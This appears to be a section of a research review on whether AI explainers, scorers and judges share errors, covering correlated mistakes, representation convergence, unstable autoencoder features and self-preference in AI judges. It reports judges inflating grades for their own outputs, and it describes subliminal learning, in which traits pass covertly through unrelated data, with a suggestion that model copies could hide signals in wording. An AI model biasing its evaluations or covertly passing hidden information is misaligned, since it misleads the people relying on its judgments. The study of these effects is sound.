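An interpreter who follows the principle of charity assumes agreement. The principle doesn't explain why two language models should share categories. There are two main explanations for this.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed in essays from about 2021, is the idea that the structure of the world makes some categories more useful than others. Someone across the room from a container of gas can't track the molecules and for most purposes doesn't need to, because the temperature and pressure carry nearly all the information that matters at a distance. Many learners with limited capacity should therefore arrive at roughly the same summaries, even if their designs differ.

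The hypothesis would give the linguist a better reason to prefer "rabbit" to "rabbit part" as a translation. Quine notes that linguists tend to assume a short word refers to a conspicuous whole object, and he accepts this as a working rule as long as nobody mistakes it for a law of speech. If the structure of the world makes whole rabbits a natural category, the rule is closer to a law than he allowed.

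The other explanation is shared training text. Two models trained on the same encyclopedias and forums could share a category that nothing outside those texts favours. Quine's remark about Frisian, Hungarian and English fits such a pair better than his example of an unknown people. Frisian is easy to translate into English because the two languages are related, and Hungarian because a shared culture has brought it closer to English. Quine warned that easy translation encourages the illusion that sentences in both languages express a neutral meaning that belongs to neither.

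Agreement between explainer and subject is a reason to trust a label if their shared categories come from the world, but it is weaker evidence if the categories come from the texts both models were trained on, because the models are then not independent sources.

Both explanations can be true of different concepts. Nearly any learner that deals with animals should form a concept of rabbits, whether it learns from photographs or from text. The sugar claim, however, falls in the same group as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer because people repeated both in the same confident tone, not because of anything about children's bodies. The explanations also overlap, because the people who wrote the texts had learned many of their categories from the world.

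Comparing models trained on different text would help to separate natural categories from shared myths, since natural categories should be more likely to persist when the text changes. Quine doubted that the equivalent question about two human cultures made sense, but researchers can at least vary a model's training text. Similarity among existing models is weaker evidence because so much of their training text overlaps.

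### Concepts without words

Even if two models share a concept, there may be no word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argue that researchers should coin new words for machine concepts.

Their best evidence comes from board games. They describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. All four had won a world championship title of some kind, yet the concepts were new to them. A language model learns from human writing, so its concepts are probably closer to human ones than AlphaZero's, but some may still have no name.

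Using a familiar word for a model's concept can also hide how it differs from the human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

They tried something similar with the word "good". Google's Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction in a set and scored them. The researchers then added a new word to its vocabulary, "good" with the same subscript, and trained only the numbers that represent this word, so that asking for a response with this quality would produce one that Gemma scores highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds, whereas someone who knew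 only the ordinary English word would expect a bad recipe. Refusals were often its lowest-scoring responses.

The effect was modest. Over 50 samples each, "extremely good" responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale and "extremely not good" responses averaged 3.2, while its usual score was 4. The experiment also concerns a preference of the whole model rather than a single feature.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, though some people expect it to close as models improve. They add that people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes alters a model's response drastically. A supporter of natural abstractions could answer that grandmasters were able to learn the concepts in the chess experiment, so perhaps any strong enough player could have found them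 in the game. The experiment does seem better evidence that people lack words for machine concepts than that those concepts are permanently alien. The sensitivity to meaningless words is harder for that supporter to explain.

Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can capture any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think such descriptions are too cumbersome for communication. Labeling pipelines typically ask for one or two sentences, so a concept that takes a paragraph to explain will get a bad label even from an explainer that can identify it correctly.

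An explainer trained on human text can therefore fail in two ways. It may lack the subject's concept, or it may have learned the concept from the same text but have no word for it, because it learned to produce the words that people use. Closer overlap in training could fix the first problem but not the second. In either case, the explainer is likely to use the nearest human term. Quine expected that anyone translating "Neutrinos lack mass" for people without physics would similarly have to invent words or distort old ones.

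A second explainer with the same vocabulary would probably choose the same term, and a scorer would interpret it in its human sense. The label could still score well on random texts, as other slightly inaccurate labels can. A feature that several explainers fail to label well may represent a concept that has no word, but low scores can also have other causes.

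## Comparisons of many models: how far errors and representations are shared

A check on a label is of little use if the scorer approves most wrong labels, and nobody appears to have measured how often scorers do this across a large set of features. Researchers have done related large-scale measurements of how often language models give the same wrong answer and how similar their activations are on the same text.

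### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. Two good models agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

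When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 42.3 per cent of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60 per cent on Helm. Random picks among the wrong options would match 12.7 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, and a third of the time on Helm, where there are four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm.

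Related models agreed more. On Hugging Face, pairs from the same company had an agreement rate 6.6 percentage points higher than other pairs, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points. Agreement also depended on accuracy, as Goel and colleagues (2025) found with a different measure. The summed regression coefficients imply that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than an average pair on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more on Helm. If one model was that far above average and the other that far below, they agreed 2 to 3 points less than an average pair. An explainer is usually much stronger than its subject, so those two are probably more like the pair with unequal accuracy, while an explainer and its scorer are probably more like the pair of accurate models.

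Company names don't reliably show which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both failed about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and they picked the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two models.

They also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which is close to what a scorer does. The error in a model's grade is then

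$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge is right on 85 per cent of questions and the model on 65 per cent. Both are wrong on 12 per cent, and they give the same answer on 60 per cent of those, so the judge wrongly marks the model right on 7.2 per cent of all questions. On another 3 per cent, the model is right and the judge marks it wrong. The model's grade is therefore 4.2 percentage points too high.

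On HELM, every judge model tested inflated the grades of models weaker than itself, often by the most for models from its own company. Judges graded stronger models too low because they could not credit correct answers they didn't have themselves.

In the invented example, the model gets 35 of every hundred questions wrong, and the judge approves 7.2 of those wrong answers, or 21 per cent. This corresponds to $f$, the share of wrong labels that pass the check. It is the product of two rates: how often the judge also fails on questions the model gets wrong (12 in 35), and how often the two then make the same mistake (60 per cent). The leaderboard averages of 42.3 and 60 per cent estimate only the second rate, and only for exam questions.

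### Errors in judging text

Judging a text is a little closer to a scorer's work than answering an exam question is. Kohli gave nine judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority answer served as the key. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

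Between any two judges, the errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Two judges that are each wrong a third of the time would both be wrong on 11 per cent of items if their errors were independent. With this correlation they are both wrong on about 20 per cent. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ among $k$ judges into a number of effective votes:

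$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

It is the variance formula for an average, rearranged to give the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as that of these nine. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

For comparison, ten human labels drawn at random for each item were worth 5.79 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. The size of the gap between humans and models may be misleading, because the human majority is the answer key. Mistakes that most people make are therefore scored as correct, which hides shared error among humans but not among models.

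On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges disagreed with the human majority. If their errors had been independent, there should have been fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong answers on these items came from answering "contradiction" too readily. The models may apply the word more broadly than people do. If so, they share a way of using the word, as an explainer and a scorer might share a loose sense of "established".

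Sharing a developer again made little difference. Models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Hossain and colleagues found the same among newer models, which they asked to judge which of two responses was better. On one test set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

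However, the average correlation between such frontier models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. This is partly because their error rates differ. Two judges with error rates of 11 and 34 per cent, roughly the averages for the two groups, can't have a correlation above about 0.49, because the weaker judge must make many errors that the stronger one doesn't. But 0.07 is still well below that limit. If this pattern carried over to labeling, a frontier explainer would share few mistakes with a small subject model and many with a frontier scorer from another company.

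A study of forecasting reports a still higher figure, but the figure is misleading. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast $p$ minus the outcome $o$, which is 1 or 0. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, and that alone makes them correlate. For two forecasters who know nothing and pick their numbers independently,

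$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o)+\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

If half the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, this comes to 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, higher than the figure for the real models. Kim and colleagues' smaller third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, has the same weakness because each error is a model's rating minus the same human rating.

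A simpler and better-supported result from the forecasts is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points.

### What could produce the overlap

Shared training text is one of several possible causes, and these comparisons do little to separate them. Another is that people who write exams try to make some wrong options tempting. Suppose every model that misses a Helm question independently picks the most tempting wrong option 75 per cent of the time and each of the other two 12.5 per cent of the time. Any two models will then agree on 59 per cent of the questions they both miss, almost exactly the observed average, though they share nothing but the question. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others and that their measure treats them all alike. But an option may also be tempting because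 it is a common misconception in the training text, in which case tempting options and shared training text are the same explanation.

Item difficulty could instead explain the judging results, since judges tend to fail together on hard items even if nothing else connects them. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of it. But an item could be easy for people and hard for every language model. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the open-weight models did, and adjusting for this barely changed the correlation among the frontier models. That adjustment can't account for items that mislead only the strongest models.

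Another possible cause of shared errors is post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behavior with human ratings and other feedback, because most companies use similar methods. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with one such method, the average error correlation among the resulting judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so that method alone doesn't seem to produce the overlap. But the training run was brief and the models were small, and the researchers say their experiments don't identify the cause of the frontier models' shared errors.

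Evidence from image classifiers suggests that models trained on the same data don't necessarily make the same mistakes. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of classifier on the same photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other kinds. When the researchers fine-tuned eight language models on the same financial news, the correlations were more widespread, which they attributed to the models' shared design. Nearly every explainer and subject also has that design, so comparing existing language models can't show how much of the overlap in their errors comes from shared training text.

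The format of a test can also produce patterns that look like shared ignorance. If several questions need the same piece of knowledge, each model should tend to get them all right or all wrong, depending on whether it has that knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups in 24 models' answers to 500 exam questions. Beyond what overall skill explains, the largest group depended on the letter of the correct answer. Each model had answered every question four times with the options in different orders, and a question changed groups when its correct answer moved from B to C. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, produced most of this effect by answering "A" 81 per cent of the time.

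Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders. The remaining effect was at the edge of statistical significance and depended mainly on two pairs of near-identical models, one of which was Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. When one model answered the questions many times, groups appeared only if all the questions in a round shared a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or worked examples in the prompt.

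This doesn't invalidate the counts of shared wrong answers. A habit of guessing "A" should matter most for weak models, but agreement was highest among accurate ones. Reversing the order of the answer labels also changed Kohli's effective votes only from 2.18 to 2.15. The finding is more relevant to correlated labeling error. An explainer that mistakes popular health claims for medical fact should mislabel many health features, and Ali found little sign of errors grouped in this way. But his test would often miss a small group. In simulations of repeated answers by a single model, it detected a common influence on nine questions at most a quarter of the time.

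Feature labeling differs from these tasks. In exams and preference tests, a model chooses from a few options that somebody else wrote, while an explainer has to say in its own words what ten snippets have in common. Two models could miss the same law questions and still describe a feature for legal writing equally well, or they could answer every question correctly and give that feature the same wrong label. The error counts make it plausible that a shared prior causes wrong labels, but they don't measure how often it does.

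### Similar representations

Shared training would be a stronger explanation if models also organised texts in similar ways internally. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent things more similarly as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. It is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

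Two models' activations usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare them directly. They give both models the same $n$ inputs and compare the relations among those inputs. A global measure such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities. A local measure finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input $i$ in model A and in model B, and counts the overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

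$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

If the inputs were health claims, a high score would mean that most of the claims closest to the sugar myth in one model were also closest to it in the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports two flaws in the evidence that larger models are more alike. Global similarity scores such as CKA rise as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs, even when the activations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Larger models tend to have more layers, so there are more comparisons and the highest score rises by chance alone.

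Their correction repeatedly shuffles which input goes with which activation in one model and recomputes the score each time. A real score counts as zero unless it is higher than the shuffled scores usually reach. When the real score is the maximum over all layers, each shuffled score is also computed as a maximum over all layers. After this correction, the growth in global similarity largely disappeared. Similarity in local neighbourhoods remained, although the distances between neighbours didn't match. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other.

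Whether the representations of different models converge is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for the best match over layers can itself make global convergence vanish. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that global and local measures also differ in what they compare, not only in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming".

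To label features, an explainer has to share the subject's sense of which texts are similar. Shared neighbourhoods are a rough measure of this, and they are the part of the measured similarity between models that has survived every correction so far. The corrected scores establish only that the overlap is above chance, which is a much weaker finding than that two models group texts identically. An average over all inputs could also hide a whole subject area in which the models group texts differently.

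Similar activations are weak evidence that models represent the world in the same way. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models with random weights had more similar activations than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing, so much of the similarity must come from their common design. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in input processing and was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that models trained on large datasets may develop similar useful structures without converging on reality.

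Jha and colleagues (2025) showed that embeddings, the vectors models use to summarise whole texts, can be translated from one model to another. Kim and colleagues suggest that the common structure this implies could explain the shared errors. It could, but translation would work equally well whether two models shared a correct grouping of health claims or a mistaken one, so its success doesn't show which they share.

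### Features that change with the seed

Labels describe individual features, which are much less stable than neighbourhoods. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. They found the same instability in three language models and on two datasets. The older type of autoencoder, which is trained with a penalty on total activity, was more stable than the newer type, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at once.

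Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses. This complicates the idea that an explainer can predict the subject's features because both models were trained on the same text. Even using the same subject, data and training method doesn't determine most of the features. If one run produces a feature for medical facts and another produces a slightly different one, perhaps one that leaves out dosages, an explainer predisposed to find a medical-facts feature may give both the same label.

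How much this matters depends on which features change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding the activations and predicting the next word, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Taken together, the unstable features also reflected a structure that recurred across runs, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

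An explainer that is told to name a concept, and whose prior is weighted towards topics with familiar names, seems most likely to mislabel features for rare surface details. Projection errors would then be common among unstable features and perhaps less common among stable ones, which have more influence on the model's behaviour. If so, the average accuracy of a set of labels could be lower than the accuracy of the labels for the most influential features.

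### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Two models can also be related in a way that readers can't detect in their outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

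In the original experiments, the transfer worked when teacher and student had started as the same model, but failed when they had started from different random weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the activations. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations along this direction, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. When a student learns to imitate those numbers, its activations shift along the same direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote, the transfer almost vanished.

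The direction for the same trait affects the numbers differently in another model. Shifting OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, had written under that trait's influence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that the signal is mostly at the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

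The effect is fragile in some settings. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. They found that the transfer was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50 per cent of answers when its standard opening instructions were present and in 13 per cent when they were missing.

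Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Their main experiment also varied the sources of relatedness separately, which was not possible in any of the error counts. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, released in versions that differ in their starting weights, in the order of the training data (Pythia) or in the training text itself (OLMo). The table gives the share of students that ended up preferring the animal more than every control student did, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming it.

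| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: share | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: share | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order or text | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data order or text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

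Some transfer occurred in every row, so no single one of these shared properties is necessary. But transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same model. Among the OLMo models, the median rise was about one point higher for models that shared training text than for models that shared neither text nor weights, and about seven points higher for copies of the same model. If labeling errors behaved the same way, shared training text would matter much less than shared weights. This is very uncertain, because the trait transferred here was a liking for bears, which is a preference, whereas a feature label may describe a factual concept, such as one in medicine.

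Part of the signal lies simply in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had only the same overall frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Traits can also cross between model families when the training data is ordinary prose instead of numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which a set of concise answers carried a bias from one family to another, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect the bias in the data. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so an explainer and a subject from different developers may be related through a third model.

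The ordinary labeling pipeline seems fairly safe from subliminal learning itself, because the scorer only reads the labels and isn't trained on them. The verbalisers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more exposed, because training adjusts two copies of the subject together, one that writes the explanation and one that reads it. Small choices of wording that mean nothing to a human reader could therefore carry information between the copies, as the choice of numbers does in subliminal learning. Having an unrelated model paraphrase the explanations should remove many of these cues. If the reconstruction then got much worse even though the meaning had stayed the same, the copies had been relying on them.

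## Experiments on evaluators: self-recognition and self-preference

Feature scorers are a special case of language models used as judges, which researchers have studied much more closely. Developers often use these judges to grade answers or pick the better of two. Judges tend to rate their own answers highly. Proposed explanations are that they recognise their own writing, that they favor any text they find predictable, that their answers really are better, or that they repeat the mistake they made when answering. If scorers behave like judges, each of these causes would affect feature labels differently.

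### Recognising one's own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. The paper defines self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others, and self-preference as its tendency to favor its own text. Both definitions concern only behavior and don't imply that a model has any notion of itself.

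Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which already had human summaries. In one collection, XSUM, each model summary was a single sentence of at most 30 words, close to the length of a feature label. In the main test, a model saw an article with two summaries, one of them its own. The researchers asked it which summary it had written and, in a separate prompt, which was better. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the results because order had a large effect. When the order changed, Llama 2 reversed its preference 89 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 per cent and GPT-4 25 per cent.

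All three models identified their own summaries more often than chance. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time when distinguishing its summaries from those by the other two models and humans, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. Recognition was much worse when a model saw one summary at a time and had to say whether it had written it. Only GPT-4 could still distinguish authors somewhat, and it strongly tended to answer no, even for its own summaries.

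The models also preferred their own summaries. This can be shown without knowing which summary is better. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70 per cent chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60 per cent chance. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one model overrates its own summary. In the experiment, the scores added up to more than 100 per cent for every pair of models.

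To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries of 500 articles, then tested them on the other 500. Recognition rose above 90 per cent, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it across the trained versions. Training on one news collection had a similar effect when the models were tested on the other.

To check whether the trained models preferred their own summaries because training had improved them, the researchers had judges compare those summaries with the originals. The average preference for the trained models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below even. To test whether any training would have had the same effect, the researchers trained further versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These versions fell on the same line relating self-recognition to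 self-preference. The researchers also told the models who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favored whichever summary was labeled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues call this evidence for a causal link, not proof of one. The controls leave open at least one other explanation, that the training taught the model which answer to give rather than how to recognize its own writing. The training question and the preference question had nearly the same format, with two summaries and a reply of "1" or "2". A model that has learned to reply with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. Its self-recognition and self-preference scores would then rise together even if recognition had no effect on how it judges quality. A model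 trained to pick the longer summary might also do that in both tests, which would put it on the same line.

Results for individual summaries are also mixed. After full training on XSUM, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2.

Later work has found that many models are weak at recognising their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that their accuracy at naming the author of a text was close to random guessing. When asked only whether they had written a text, most scored below the 90 per cent that a model would get by always answering no, and they rarely identified a text as their own. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a more positive result from Ackerman and colleagues, in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text across several tasks. The base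 version, trained only on general text, performed poorly. In that case at least, recognition seems to come from later training and not from the general text that an explainer and a subject are most likely to share.

### Favoring predictable text

A judge could favor its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favor text they find familiar, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

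$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Predictable text has low perplexity. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, since it was built from tokens the model considered likely.

"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" tested eight models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 picked the same answer 94.5 per cent of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 picked the same one only 42.5 per cent of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Most of the others showed little bias, and three slightly underrated their own answers.

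The researchers could also compute perplexity for six of the models. Five clearly favored the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the models treated their own answers much like anyone else's. This suggests that authorship mattered only because a model's own text is more predictable to it.

If models favor their own text because they find it predictable, the bias should extend to related models, because models with similar training find similar text predictable. But the evidence has a large gap, because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had by far the strongest bias. One of the smaller models, oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the explanation badly. It favored predictable text more than people did but underrated its own text.

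*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a result against the familiarity explanation. Its judges rated selections made by themselves and by other models, which carried no personal writing style to notice. Each judge had a distinctive pattern of selection, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But self-preference was not significant after accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. Judges did rate their own selections higher when these were correctly attributed (5.16 on average) than when they were falsely attributed to another model (4.60).

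### When the judge's own answer is better

A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent judgment of quality from the score a judge gives its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoid the need for such judgments by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

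The strongest judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and the judge chose its own, that choice was right about 95 to 97 per cent of the time in mathematics and 81 to 89 per cent in the other two subjects. By this measure, only 3 to 5 per cent of the apparent self-preference in mathematics, and 11 to 19 per cent in the other subjects, could be bias.

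These percentages are high partly because the strongest judges rarely make mistakes. When Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer and the other model had the right one, it chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent on factual questions. The two results are compatible. Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions, and exactly one answer to each is correct: the judge's on 95 questions and the other model's on five. If the judge chooses its own answer on all 95, and on 86 per cent of the other five, it chooses its own 99.3 times on average. About 96 per cent of those choices are correct, even though the judge chooses its own answer in most of the cases where that answer is wrong.

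In this experiment, stronger judges were worse at identifying their own errors, at least on mathematics and factual questions. Letting them reason at length before giving a verdict helped considerably.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether such a judge is favoring itself at all. If a question was too hard for it to answer, the judge may be unable to recognise a right answer from anyone. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The measure of self-preference is the difference this makes:

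$$\Delta = s(\text{own inferior answer}) - s(\text{another model's inferior answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the competitor's better one. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62 per cent. For other models' wrong answers, the probability was about 43 per cent, so only 19 points of the original 62 had anything to do with authorship.

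The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. On average, it removed 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In many results the bias turned negative, which counts as a reduction of more than 100 per cent, so the average doesn't mean that about a tenth of the bias remained in each case. Several large Qwen models kept a clear bias.

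Most surprisingly, on the XSUM news collection, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47 per cent of the time and for other models' inferior summaries about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 also voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models', and the pattern held on both news collections. Each result rests on 59 to 173 summaries and on GPT-5's judgment of which summary was better. The models had not been trained to recognise their own work, so the results cast doubt on the idea that GPT-4 normally favours its own summaries, but they don't explain the linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues found after such training.

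With the control applied, Roytburg and colleagues also found weaker support for longer reasoning, which reduced the remaining bias in some models and increased it in others.

This correction subtracts the errors a judge would also have made about other models' answers. That gives a better measure of favoritism, but those errors still matter when the judge is checking labels. They count towards $f$, the share of wrong labels that pass the check, which was the important quantity in the earlier calculation about scorers. A judge that accepts 43 per cent of wrong answers from every model, including itself, is a bad judge even though it shows no favoritism.

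Judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges yes-or-no questions that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether some code passes a particular test. Among outputs that had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

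On the programming questions, most of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but GPT-5 was right on 97 per cent of these questions, so both rates in the ratio were probably quite low. On simple instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so.

A plausible reason for the high ratios in programming is that a model misinterprets a task in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it. This could happen even if the judge neither recognises its own work nor is biased towards it. Recognition may still contribute, since Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. They also found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they assessed each one separately.

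### Bias towards related models

If shared misconceptions are responsible, a judge should also be too generous to other models that have them. There is evidence of this when the judge and the other model have a known connection. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines judges that grade models trained on text written by another language model. The judges favored models whose training text came from the judge itself, from a model that the judge was derived from or that was derived from the judge, or from a model in the same family. This bias was harder to detect than previously identified biases.

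A labeling pipeline could unintentionally use a grader whose training is connected to the explainer's. For example, the verbaliser of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first learned to write explanations from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. If a Claude model then graded those explanations, it would be grading the output of a model trained partly on Claude's writing, even if the explainer had started as a copy of another company's model.

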